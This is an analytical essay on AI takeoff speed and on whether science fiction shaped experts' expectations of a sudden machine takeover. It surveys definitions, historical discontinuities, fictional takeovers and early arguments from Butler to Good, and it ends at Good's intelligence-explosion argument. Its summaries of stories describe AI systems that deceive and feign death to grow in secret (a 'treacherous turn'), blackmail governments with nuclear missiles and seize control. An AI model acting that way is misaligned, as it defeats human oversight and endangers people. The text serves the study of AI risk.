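# Fictional sudden-takeover scenarios and expert beliefs about AI takeoff speed

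## Takeoff speed and what would count as influence

In discussions of artificial intelligence, "takeoff" means the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Experts disagree about how long this will take, with some expecting days or months and others years or decades. The speed matters because a takeoff over a single weekend would leave nobody time to notice a mistake and fix it, while one lasting twenty years would leave room for laws, tests and second attempts.

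Critics of the idea of a sudden takeoff say experts absorbed it from science fiction, in which machines often become conscious and seize the world before anyone can react. Defenders reply that the idea rests on arguments, chiefly the statistician I. J. Good's idea that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", and that these arguments would be just as good without the stories. Both sides are making a claim about history, so evidence can bear on it. But the evidence is scattered across stories, footnotes, interviews, experiments and surveys, and it is easy to misread unless one is clear about what takeoff means and what would show that a story changed an expert's mind.

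### Duration, jumps and takeovers

The simplest way to describe a takeoff is by how long it lasts. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run prospects of AI, repeats the categories from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*: a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. (A superintelligence is an intellect far better than the best humans in nearly every field.) An older pair of terms distinguishes a hard takeoff, which lasts hours to months and gives little warning, from a soft takeoff, which spreads over years or decades. Some current estimates fall between the two. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) defines the takeoff period as the time between a model that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every domain, and estimates that it would last 18 months if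 a lab goes at full speed.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed defining takeoff speed by world economic growth instead of by how long the transition takes. Under his definition, takeoff is slow if output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that this definition and Bostrom's can classify the same takeoff differently, because a laboratory might make rapid gains in private before they affect the economy. Even a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would be fast by ordinary standards, since doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, several times the world economy's current rate.

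The economist Robin Hanson usually appears on the slow side too. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, Hanson rejects the idea of one project leaving the rest of the world behind, but has argued that AI could have the economy doubling in a matter of months. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that people say "slow" when they mean "smooth", and that a smooth takeoff may well finish sooner.

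Two hypothetical growth patterns illustrate the dispute. If the first doubling of AI capability takes 12 months and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before it, the total time never exceeds 24 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. The tenth doubling, which leaves capability about a thousand times higher than at the start, takes roughly 17 hours. If every doubling instead takes 12 months, ten doublings take ten years and capability never jumps overnight. An observer at month 12 could not tell the two patterns apart, because capability would have doubled once in each.

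Experts disagree about which pattern holds, and there are many possibilities between and beyond these two. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes a fraction q of the time before it, with q below 1, the infinite series takes T/(1 − q) months. With a first doubling of 12 months, raising q from 0.5 to 0.9 moves the limit from two years out to ten, and the first ten doublings take about six and a half years. If each doubling instead takes 10% *longer* than the last, ten of them take about sixteen years and there is no limit date.

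*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses the slang terms "foom" for accelerating progress and "fizzle" for slowing progress. In a foom, a given proportional improvement in AI software produces a more than proportional improvement in the research that AI then does, so progress accelerates. In a fizzle, the research improves less than proportionally, so progress slows down. The steady 12-month case is the boundary between the two, where the improvement is exactly proportional.

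In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) credits the shrinking-doublings argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. He also quotes a compact version from a 1996 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became the best-known advocate of a hard takeoff and later marked the article obsolete. Their version was about computer speed. Once machines design the processors, faster processors make the designers faster too. Chalmers distinguishes this from Good's intelligence explosion, since a mind could get faster without getting more intelligent, or the reverse.

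Chalmers grants that physics rules out infinitely many doublings, but the argument requires only that the limit be far above the human level. It also requires a quantity that can double. Processor speed fits that description well enough, but it is much less clear that intelligence does. Chalmers assumes a single scale of intelligence for simplicity.

Real quantities do sometimes grow with shrinking doubling times for a while. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the example of human population. Starting from about 200 million people two thousand years ago, the first doubling took 1,100 years, and the next four took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Then birth rates fell and the doubling times stopped shrinking, so this kind of growth can end well short of any dramatic limit.

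A discontinuity is a single step in capability worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example of how to measure one. A quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls jumps of ten to a hundred years moderate and bigger ones large, and it calls a jump "robust" only if it breaks clearly from a well-established trend.

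AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) measured 38 historical trends this way and found ten events that produced large, robust jumps. Nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of progress in energy released per weight of explosive. The performance of the best chess programs never jumped by more than ten years of progress between 1984 and 2018. The researchers looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so they treat their count as a loose upper bound on how common such jumps are.

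Whether progress looks like a sudden jump also depends heavily on the curve one draws through the earlier points. The steamship *Great Eastern* was around 400 years ahead of schedule if ship size had been growing exponentially. On a hyperbolic trend, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last, it was only 11 or 13 years early. Someone who already expects acceleration will therefore find fewer jumps in the record.

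This is why a takeoff can be very fast without any discontinuity. In the halving example, every step follows the pattern, yet progress in the last month is too fast to follow. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* concedes that a feedback loop of this kind is not strictly a discontinuity, though it could look much like one to the people living through it. The Google DeepMind document relies on the same distinction. It assumes that capability rises fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort, but not that it rises smoothly over time, because AI systems doing research could make the research effort itself increase sharply.

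Conversely, one breakthrough might deliver thirty years of progress in an afternoon, after which work returns to its old pace and superintelligence is still decades away.

Whether machines end up in control is a separate question from how fast AI advances. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines a gap between what AI can do and what human safeguards can control. That gap widens whenever AI's abilities grow faster than the safeguards improve, with or without a sudden jump, and a system can be badly controlled even when nothing is accelerating. Rapid progress is also not a catastrophe by itself. Suddenness does make one route to a takeover easier, though. AI Impacts observes that a single party arguably needs some large discontinuity to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

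The distinction between takeover and takeoff matters for any criticism of science fiction, because a story can have a sudden takeover without a takeoff. A computer that is already brilliant when someone switches it on, and attacks that same evening, has not become any smarter. A reader could learn to expect betrayal from such a story without learning anything about how quickly machines improve.

### Whose beliefs, and what influence means

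"Expert" can mean two groups. The first is the thousands of AI researchers who publish technical work and sometimes answer surveys about the future, few of whom write about takeoff. The second is the much smaller group who do write about it, including some philosophers, economists, safety researchers and forecasters. Chalmers remarked in 2010 that the discussion had taken place mostly outside universities, on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops organized by the independent Singularity Institute. This second group produced most of the arguments, and its members may well have read more science fiction than the average computer scientist. Large surveys, however, mainly reach the first group. Evidence that fiction influenced the people who wrote the arguments would therefore tell us little about the researchers surveyed, and a survey that found no influence would not rule it out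 among the writers.

For this dispute, fiction counts as an influence if experts would have held different beliefs about takeoff speed without the stories. This standard is demanding, because a novel could lead a researcher to enter the field without affecting whether they expect takeoff to take months or decades.

Some writers have stated the route of transmission as fact. Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?*, a 2012 follow-up to Chalmers, describes the ideas as spreading over many decades from science fiction to popular science magazines and then to serious philosophers. The ideas probably did appear in that order. Chalmers also names an early precursor, John Campbell's 1932 short story "The Last Evolution", published 33 years before Good's best-known paper.

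But an earlier date is weak evidence of influence, because science fiction is so large that some writer will have reached almost any idea before scientists did. To establish that Campbell's story influenced Good or Solomonoff, one would have to show that one of them had encountered it or a story descended from it, had taken the idea of a fast takeoff from it, and would not have reached that idea unaided. Campbell's story also predates *The Singularity*, but Chalmers mentions no story in explaining the paper's origins. Chalmers traces the interest to student days, before hearing the word "singularity", and credits an invitation to a 2009 conference with prompting further thought.

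Resemblance doesn't prove influence either. Anyone who adds up a series of doubling times that starts at 12 months and keeps halving will get 24 months, whatever fiction they have read. A novelist who needs the crisis to fit inside one book will also choose a short timetable. The two timetables would match even though neither caused the other. Selection is also a problem, because a critic who looks for stories that resemble a hard takeoff will find them and won't count the stories in which machines take a century to gain control.

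Even solid proof of influence would not settle whether a sudden takeoff is likely, since a belief that came from a film can be true. It would change how much weight an outsider should give to the experts' belief. Agreement among a hundred experts is some evidence if each of them worked through the arguments, but if they all got the belief from the same film, their agreement is only about as much evidence as one person having seen it.

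### Four hypotheses about the stories

The critics hypothesize that stories gave experts the belief itself. In their account, people encountered sudden takeovers in fiction, came to feel that a real one would happen that way, and found or accepted the arguments afterwards.

A weaker possibility is that people came to expect a fast takeoff through reasoning, and stories only supplied vivid examples and words that helped them explain, name and remember the idea. A defender of the hard takeoff can readily accept this.

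Stories and arguments may also have grown from common sources. Novelists and scientists lived through the same growth in computing and read the same popular science, and some people were both. Vernor Vinge, who introduced the term "singularity" for the point after which superhuman intelligence makes the future hard for humans to foresee, wrote science fiction and taught computer science. If so, the arguments would have been much the same without the stories, because their common sources would still have existed.

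The last hypothesis, contrary to the critics, is that stories pushed experts *away* from sudden scenarios. Serious researchers may have been embarrassed to sound like they were describing a film. The plots may also have had an effect, because a war that humans can fight and win makes a better story than one that ends almost immediately. Bostrom calls the tendency to judge futures likelier because they would make good stories "good-story bias", and here it would favor the long war. In either case, experts would expect a slower takeoff than they would have without the stories.

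Each hypothesis leads one to expect different things from the four main kinds of evidence.

| If stories... | Citations | Testimony | Arguments | Surveys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gave experts the belief | Papers lean on stories at the point where they state a speed | Experts held the view before they met any argument for it | The case for speed has a hole that only the plot fills | Readers of such fiction expect faster takeoffs than colleagues with similar training |
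| gave only examples and words | Stories appear as illustrations beside arguments that do the work | Experts remember using stories to explain a view they already had | The case survives the removal of every story | Reading habits go with vocabulary but not with expected speed |
| shared sources with the arguments | Papers and stories draw on the same science | Experts and novelists name the same early influences | People who read no science fiction reach the same argument | Any link between reading and expected speed fades after allowing for interest in technology |
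| pushed experts away | Papers mention stories in order to disown them | Experts recall avoiding sudden scenarios for fear of ridicule, or picturing a long war | Writers soften their claims about speed without giving a reason | Experts expect slower takeoffs when a question brings films to mind |

All of these tests are imperfect. Scientists rarely cite the novels they read as teenagers, so a reference list without fiction is only weak evidence against the critics. Testimony is also unreliable, because people are often wrong about where their beliefs came from, and an expert suspected of copying a film has an incentive to credit a textbook instead.

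Arguments are the easiest of the four kinds of evidence to inspect, but it is easy to read too much into them. If the case for a hard takeoff holds up without the stories, a person could have reached it by reasoning alone, but a story may still have prompted them to look for the argument. A gap in the argument doesn't show that fiction filled it, because an analogy with evolution or overconfidence could have done so instead. In a survey, a link between reading and belief might mean only that people who already find sudden change plausible enjoy books about it. An experiment that assigns the stories at random would avoid this problem, but it would measure the effect of one story on one afternoon, while the critics' charge is about decades of exposure.

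Different hypotheses can also be true of different people. One researcher may have got a belief in fast takeoff from a novel, a second may have borrowed only a catchphrase, and a third may have kept quiet about fast takeoff for years because it sounded like a film. Fiction's average effect across the three could be near zero even though it moved two of them in opposite directions.

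## How fast machines take over in fiction

Critics who blame science fiction for the idea of a hard takeoff assume that the genre mostly showed sudden takeovers. If it didn't, an expert who absorbed its usual pace would have learned to expect a slower takeoff. The table compares eleven works that historians of the idea tend to mention. "Awakening" means the point at which a machine starts pursuing its own goals, and "control" means the point at which humans can no longer easily stop it. The times are approximate because few of the works say exactly when events happen.

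| Work | Time from awakening to control | Mechanism | Warning signs | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Karel Čapek, *R.U.R.* (1920) | About ten years of mass production, then a short revolt | Revolt by artificial workers | Fits of defiance, which the factory treats as a defect | Robots kill everyone except one man |
| John Campbell, "The Last Evolution" (1932) | No seizure of control; centuries of partnership | Machines design better minds to fight off an alien invasion | The invasion itself | Humanity dies out and its machines survive |
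| Jack Williamson, "With Folded Hands" (1947) | Weeks or months in one town | Robots take over all work in order to protect people | Their inventor explains the danger | Permanent supervision |
| Fredric Brown, "Answer" (1954) | Seconds | Networking of computers on 96 billion planets | None | The machine declares itself God |
| Arthur C. Clarke, "Dial F for Frankenstein" (1964 or 1965) | Less than a day | Networking of telephone systems | Every telephone rings at once | Chaos, and the end of human control |
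| D. F. Jones, *Colossus* (1966) | Days or weeks | Self-improvement, plus command of nuclear missiles | The computer demands a link to its Soviet rival | Rule by nuclear threat |
| Thomas J. Ryan, *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) | Years, and never complete | Self-copying and self-improvement | Break-ins at many computers | The program turns on humans |
| Greg Bear, "Blood Music" (1983) | Weeks inside one man, then much faster | Engineered cells get smarter as they multiply | Changes in the man's body | The cells remake their hosts |
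| *The Terminator* (1984) | Moments | Awakening of a military network | None | Nuclear war, then decades of fighting that humans win |
| Vernor Vinge, *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) | Days, with most of the growth at the end | An ancient program revives and expands its own abilities | Some researchers suspect it and prepare to flee | It conquers many worlds before a counterweapon stops it |
| Charles Stross, *Accelerando* (2005) | Decades | Growth in computing and self-improving minds | Constant and public | Ordinary humans retreat to the margins |

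By this count, machines (or cells) take control within months in seven of the eleven works, so the critics' premise holds up reasonably well for takeovers but less well for takeoff. Six of the works include some form of self-improvement, but only *Colossus*, "Blood Music" and *A Fire Upon the Deep* combine it with a quick seizure of power. The intelligence in "Blood Music" consists of engineered blood cells, so only two of the stories have computers that make themselves smarter and take control within weeks.

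Of the six self-improvement stories, only Campbell's is older than Good's 1965 paper on the intelligence explosion. Later novelists could have picked up the idea from Good, directly or indirectly, so a novel may resemble the scientific arguments because the novelist drew on them.

### Sudden awakenings and self-improvement

Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein" has one of the fastest takeovers in the table. Engineers have linked the world's telephone systems by satellite, and on December 1, 1975, every telephone rings. Sullivan (1997) explained in a mailing-list post about the singularity that the switches, computers, electronic libraries and tracking systems have together reached "criticality" and become conscious. In *The Coming Superbrain*, the journalist John Markoff (2009) compared the network to a newborn baby that causes global chaos as it takes over financial, transport and military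 systems.

The network doesn't need to get smarter after it wakes up, because people have already connected it to everything that matters. The story therefore has a discontinuity and a takeover but no takeoff. Brown's "Answer" uses the same device in less than a page. One man throws a switch that joins all the computers in the universe, and another asks the combined machine whether there is a God. It replies that there is one now, and when the first man lunges for the switch, a bolt of lightning strikes him down.

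Such a story doesn't always put readers off the technology it depicts. History of Information's *Arthur C. Clarke Publishes "Dial F for Frankenstein"* notes that Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, credited the story as an inspiration.

*Colossus* does include self-improvement. The American government gives a computer command of its nuclear missiles and seals it off to prevent tampering. Colossus detects a Soviet counterpart and demands a link. The two machines begin with elementary mathematics and soon go beyond anything their designers know. When the governments cut the connection, the machines launch missiles to force them to restore it.

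lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk, summarizes the novel as an arms race in which one of the computers improves itself enough to take control of the planet. That is fair, but I. J. Good's mechanism may not be doing much of the work. A computer with the missiles and no off switch could have blackmailed both governments without learning any new mathematics.

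The nonfiction author Cade reached a similar conclusion in the same year through political reasoning, as lukeprog points out. Cade argued that any nation that paid for a superhuman machine would want to use it fully, including to make major decisions. The machine would give worse advice if the nation withheld information, but sharing everything would amount to surrendering the country to it. Cade expected the process to end with a single authority ruling the Earth. None of this requires the machine to improve itself. Neither author needed to have read the other, since anyone following the news in 1966 knew about the arms race, which fits the hypothesis that stories and arguments had common sources.

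In *The Adolescence of P-1*, the self-improvement loop is slow. The program starts as a worm, software that copies itself from computer to computer, and at first it can only learn to break into new systems. According to lukeprog's summary, it later works out how to increase its own intelligence and starts protecting itself and acquiring resources. It also fakes its own death so that it can keep growing in secret, which means its return would seem sudden to anyone who believed it was gone. A reader could come away expecting a slow takeoff, a takeover without warning, or both.

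*The Terminator* is probably the best known of these stories. Skynet, a military computer project, becomes self-aware and decides to get rid of humans. In the 1984 film, a soldier from the future says that it made this decision in a microsecond, but nobody explains how it became so capable. In the 1991 sequel, Skynet goes online on August 4, 1997, learns "at a geometric rate" and becomes self-aware 25 days later, on August 29.

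Skynet's rise would count as a hard takeoff under most definitions. Taken literally, though, a geometric rate means that every doubling takes the same short time, so Skynet's growth rate stays constant rather than increasing. Skynet starts a nuclear war on the day it becomes self-aware, but then spends about three decades fighting the survivors and loses. Bostrom's good-story bias would favor this kind of long, winnable war. A viewer might remember the surprise attack, but the film also shows humans recovering from it.

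The closest match to a hard takeoff is Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which researchers at an isolated laboratory revive an ancient program that grows for days, with most of the growth at the very end. The novel is weak evidence that fiction gave experts the idea, because Vinge had already described the singularity in nonfiction in 1983. Bear's "Blood Music" is a better candidate, and Vinge cited Bear in a 1993 essay on the singularity for a picture of major changes within hours.

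*R.U.R.* is at the other extreme. Its robots are workers made of artificial flesh, and the factory sells them for a decade before they revolt. A scientist at the factory, rather than the robots themselves, altered their design, and the robots don't know how they are made. The only copy of the formula burns shortly before they win, so they can't make more robots and face extinction.

The robots of "With Folded Hands" also have all the ability they need from the start. They follow their instructions to serve people and guard them from harm so thoroughly that they forbid anything risky. *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, an encyclopedia article, describes the robots scrutinizing every human action and lobotomizing people who resist. People mostly let the robots in willingly because the service is so good.

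*Accelerando* has the longest treatment of the singularity, which unfolds over three generations of one family. Everyone can see computing power rising throughout the book, and by the end the inner solar system belongs to minds that ordinary humans can't understand. The book probably draws on the nonfiction debate more than any other work in the table, and it has one of the slowest timetables.

### How people choose the examples

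People remember most of these eleven works in this debate because they resemble later ideas about AI risk, so a high share of takeovers among them is little evidence about science fiction as a whole. Takeovers on the list would look faster if it included Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), in which linked war computers wake up and kill all but five people, and slower if it included Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), in which the machines that manage the world economy take charge so gently that hardly anyone notices. If the list included a few dozen stories about robot butlers and ships' computers, takeovers would be a small minority.

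The timeline by lukeprog shows how this selection works. It collects novel ideas up to 1993 about AI as a potential catastrophe, so it includes stories because they anticipated later concepts, and it describes them in terms their writers didn't have. The entry for Williamson's "With Folded Hands" uses "perverse instantiation", Bostrom's term for a machine carrying out an instruction in a way nobody wanted. The entry for Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* uses "treacherous turn", his term for a machine that behaves well until it is strong enough to stop pretending.

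The timeline's entry for *R.U.R.* describes robots that "grow in power and intelligence", which sounds like a takeoff to anyone who already has the idea. The entry doesn't mention the burned formula. Including such resemblances is reasonable in a history of ideas, since anyone looking for first appearances has to look for them. But when a commenter asked about the timeline's purpose, lukeprog replied that it might help people estimate how often others reach such conclusions independently. That estimate would also require knowing how many people wrote about thinking machines and reached different conclusions.

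### Systematic studies of AI in fiction

Several research groups have looked at larger collections, and none of them recorded speed.

*Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022) covers 115 fictional AIs from works dating from 1912 to 2019. The team chose them with six critics and a writer from Japan's association of science fiction writers. Of these works, 55 first appeared in Japan and 52 in the United States, and 93 were novels. The team recorded 20 facts about each AI, including how friendly, conscious, humanlike and connected to networks it was. One of the 20 is the ability to learn, but it doesn't cover how quickly the AI learns or how long the AI takes to gain power.

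A statistical grouping then produced four types:

| Type | Number | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 46 | Astro Boy; the robots of Asimov's *I, Robot* |
| Buddy | 26 | HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* |
| Infrastructure | 25 | Skynet; Wintermute in William Gibson's *Neuromancer* |
| Machine | 18 | Inflexible single-purpose devices |

Infrastructure AIs are the type best placed for a sudden takeover because they are highly networked and good at learning. They are also friendly on average, scoring 0.82 out of 1, almost the same as the human type, so Skynet is not typical of its category.

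Osawa and colleagues found no infrastructure AI from before 1970 and suggest that the type grew out of computers and telecommunications. But Brown's linked computers and Clarke's telephone network both predate 1970 and seem to belong to this type, so the starting date probably reflects which works the experts chose. Where several AIs were similar, the experts kept only the original, so Skynet and a hundred imitations would count as one AI. That is sensible for mapping the genre's range of ideas, but it can't show what a typical reader or viewer encountered.

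Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025), in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, searched the Internet Movie Database for keywords about robots and artificial intelligence and found 113 films. They ran 565 pages of plot synopses through software that groups passages by shared words. The largest of the six groups, "antagonist", held 27% of the classified text and consisted mostly of the *Terminator* films, *RoboCop* and the animated film *9*. Its characteristic words include "door", "shoot", "gun", "run" and "truck".

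Those words describe a chase, which suggests that hostile-AI films mostly show people escaping from machines. The takeover itself may get a minute of explanation or have happened before the film starts. However, the percentages refer to passages, so they don't give the share of films with a hostile AI. The keyword search also returned some films that fit the topic poorly, including *The Imitation Game*, which is about Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking. The 11 characteristics that Peiro and colleagues recorded for each film cover its production and earnings, such as its director, budget and box office, but not the timing of its plot.

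*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) is the broadest survey, covering 300 works of fiction and nonfiction. Cave and Dihal sorted the contents into four hopes, each with a matching fear. For example, they matched the hope of a life free of work with the fear of becoming redundant, and the hope of power over others with the fear that AI will turn against its makers. They call this last fear, the relevant one for takeovers, "uprising". The category doesn't distinguish takeovers by speed, so it includes both Čapek's ten years and Brown's few seconds.

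*Reflecting on the presence of science fiction robots in computing literature* (2019) analyzed 121 mentions of fictional robots and found that most were neutral or utopian in tone. Philosophical papers mentioned them more often than technical ones. This is slight evidence against the view that *The Terminator* heavily influences computer scientists, although a frightening film could easily influence researchers who cite friendlier robots in their papers.

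A study of how fast fictional machines take over would not be especially difficult. Researchers would record when each machine awakens, when it gains control, and whether its abilities grow in between, then weight the results by audience size. Until someone does this, only examples support the claim that fiction *mostly* showed sudden takeovers.

### Why fiction is a poor guide to speed

*Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence* argues that science fiction shifts the weight that researchers and the public give to different scenarios. If so, it matters what determines the timing of a plot. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, says AI in fiction can supply metaphors for thought experiments but not valid forecasts, because it is drama written for a popular audience. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, gives four reasons AI fiction can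 mislead people about the future. Avin doesn't apply them to takeoff speed, but each has implications for it.

Writers need to entertain because their income depends on popularity, and Avin sees no reason to think that what entertains people also guides them well. The need to entertain probably discourages writers from depicting either very slow or very fast takeovers. Decades of gradual change are hard to dramatize, and a takeover that succeeds completely in seconds leaves the characters with nothing to do. Brown's "Answer" is short enough for such a takeover to work, but a two-hour film needs characters who can still fight back.

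Writers also give AI a body because audiences find a robot or an android easier to grasp than an algorithm or a network. This would tend to push stories away from the intelligence explosion. A robot army takes time to build and move, and a program rewriting itself overnight gives filmmakers very little to show. The human type is the largest in the collection by Osawa and colleagues, with 40% of the AIs, and these characters mostly live and work at human speed.

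The third problem is a lack of diversity. Avin means partly that fiction leaves out many people's perspectives, and partly that a few very popular works receive most of the attention. The second point helps the critics. Counting titles can't show what experts absorbed, because far more people have seen *The Terminator* than have read *The Adolescence of P-1*. Even if most stories about AI contain no sudden takeover, the stories people see most often might contain one.

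Finally, authors face little accountability for their predictions. Readers and critics judge their work as fiction, and hardly anyone expects it to prepare them for the future. Clarke dated the end of human control to 1975, and nobody held him to account when the year passed. Avin thinks it reasonable to argue that this does limited harm, since experts who try to predict the future of AI also tend to do quite poorly.

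## What the early papers took from fiction

The first arguments that machines would overtake humanity appeared in a handful of publications, from a newspaper letter in 1863 to a mathematical article in 1985. In each one, a story could have supplied the claim about speed, illustrated some other point or played no visible part. Alan Turing and I. J. Good both mention fiction at the crucial point in their arguments, but neither takes a claim about speed from it.

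### From Butler to Turing

Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer in New Zealand, published *Darwin among the Machines* in a Christchurch newspaper in June 1863 under the name "Cellarius". The letter applies Charles Darwin's theory of evolution, then less than four years old, to machinery. Butler argues that people are creating their own successors by making machines steadily more powerful and better at regulating themselves, and that "in the course of ages" humans will become the inferior race and be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans.

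Butler did think machines were advancing quickly, but he was comparing them with animals and plants, which evolve very slowly. He marveled at the progress from a simple lever to the machinery of the *Great Eastern*, a steamship that later appeared in AI Impacts' search for discontinuities.

The letter contains part of the later argument for an intelligence explosion, since Butler points out that machines already help to make other machines. But he didn't expect major consequences soon, because machines would need people to build, feed and repair them until they developed reproductive organs of their own, which seemed to him very remote. As long as humans did part of the work, each generation of machines could arrive no faster than humans could work. Butler ends by demanding the immediate destruction of every machine because people grow more dependent on machines every day, but he doesn't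 predict a sudden attack.

Butler expanded these ideas into three chapters of the satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), set in a country that has got rid of most of its machinery. A scholar there makes the case for doing so and reports the view of more relaxed people that the revolution will hardly come "in ten thousand years, or ten times that" and will be so gradual that nobody will mind. The scholar finds this attitude horrifying but doesn't offer a shorter timetable. Elsewhere the scholar worries about how rapidly machines are changing, though again by comparison with living things. Anyone who took the pace of *Erewhon* literally would expect an extremely soft takeoff.

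Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, expected something much quicker. In a 1951 lecture, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", he said that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", because machines wouldn't die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's 'Erewhon'".

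Turing brings in Butler's novel *Erewhon* after the claim about speed, to illustrate what machine control would be like. He almost certainly knew how slow Butler's version was, because the bibliography of his 1950 paper, "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", lists the novel's three chapters on machines by number, and one of them contains the passage about ten thousand years. If Turing had taken the pace from *Erewhon*, his lecture would have put the overtaking thousands of years after the first thinking machines.

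Turing's reasons, the machines' immortality and their ability to converse, don't establish whether "not long" meant a week or a generation. Neither reason involves machines redesigning themselves, so Turing expected a quick overtaking without an intelligence explosion. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on AI as a threat to humanity's existence, calls most thinking about human-level AI before 2000 "extremely speculative". It quotes Turing's 1950 admission that he had no very convincing positive arguments, although he was discussing thinking machines in general. Because his reasoning was so thin, stories may have helped persuade him, but the one story he names would have pushed a reader toward the opposite view of speed.

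Turing also gave a radio talk on the subject in 1951. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a passage in which Turing imagines keeping intelligent machines in their place by turning off the power "at strategic moments", but says that humans should still feel "greatly humbled". Turing added that the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. This is compatible with the lecture, because building a thinking machine could take centuries and the overtaking could still be quick after that. Readers of old predictions can easily confuse the two periods.

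### Chain reactions

John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician who worked on both computers and the atomic bomb, was already using the word "explosive" in 1949. In lectures that year and the year before, he considered how complicated a machine must be to build another like itself. A machine has to contain a plan of its offspring as well as the equipment for making it, which suggests that the offspring will be simpler. Von Neumann thought this was true only below a certain "critical size". Above it, according to the passage lukeprog quotes, each machine could produce others more complex than itself, and the process could "become explosive".

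Von Neumann counted generations of machines in his remarks, without mentioning fiction or saying how long a generation takes. If each machine is 10% more complex than its parent, complexity doubles in a little over seven generations. That is about a week if machines reproduce daily, and more than seventy years if each generation takes a decade. A more complex machine also isn't necessarily more intelligent.

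"Critical size" is a term from nuclear physics, where a lump of uranium above a certain size can sustain a chain reaction. In the 1950 paper, Turing likened an idea that enters most minds to a neutron that enters too small a pile of uranium, where the disturbance soon dies away. In a big enough pile the disturbance keeps growing, and Turing asked whether a machine could behave like that. Good wrote of a "critical size" for mechanical brains in 1959. The telephone network in Clarke's story "Dial F for Frankenstein" also reaches "criticality", at least in Sullivan's retelling. One would expect this pattern if stories and arguments had common sources, since any educated person in the 1950s had heard of chain reactions.

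The comparison to a nuclear chain reaction may also have made a fast takeoff seem more natural than the arguments justified. An atomic bomb releases nearly all its energy in about a millionth of a second, so someone who pictures machine intelligence "going critical" will tend to picture it happening fast, even without having shown that AI research behaves like a chain reaction. If a scientist assumed a fast takeoff without arguing for it, the assumption may have come from this comparison rather than from a novel.

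### Good's intelligence explosion

Good had worked with Turing as a codebreaker during the Second World War, and developed the idea of an intelligence explosion in print over about fourteen years. In a 1951 review of the physicist Douglas Hartree's book on computers, Good suggested that a machine would probably go from being our intellectual inferior to our superior if it could do its own programming, but he gave no timetable.

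Good's *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959) went much further. It comes from a lecture at IBM in December 1958 and is mostly about perceptrons, an early type of artificial neural network, and how closely designers should copy the brain. Near the end, Good says that once people have built a good enough machine, perhaps at a cost of $100 million, they can set it to work designing an even better one. He says an "explosion" will then clearly occur, and people will hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. He thought this could lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race.

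Good expected the world to go from having no very capable machines to having plenty of excellent ones after "only a very short transition period", because a mechanical brain probably wouldn't be really useful until it was close to the critical size. That would mean people got almost nothing from the technology for years before the transition.

The 1959 lecture's claim about speed rests partly on this premise. The premise explains why there would be little warning, since no moderately useful machines would come first, but not how long the machines would need for each redesign after that. Good doesn't defend the premise, and people have since found plenty of uses for AI that was nowhere near able to design its own successor.

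Good also thought people had some choice about the speed of the transition. In the lecture, he recommended more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, because this would "lengthen the transition period" and give humans a chance to adapt. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years to develop, within a factor of one and a half, or about 13 to 30 years. As with Turing, this is the wait before the transition, and the transition itself would be much shorter.

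None of the lecture's 25 references is to fiction, and most are about neurons, brains and learning machines. The nearest thing to a monster is in a passing remark about simulating animals with very few neurons, where Good says he is "rather shaken" by the idea of a large steel lobster wandering around Westchester County, where IBM had its laboratory.

Good returned to the subject in 1962 with "The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence", an essay in *The Scientist Speculates*, a collection of what its editors, Good among them, called partly-baked ideas. The best-known version followed in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the paper that Vinge quoted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. The argument itself takes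 only a few lines:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself.
4. The same is true of the new machine, and of each one after it.
5. Therefore there will be an intelligence explosion, which will leave human intelligence far behind.

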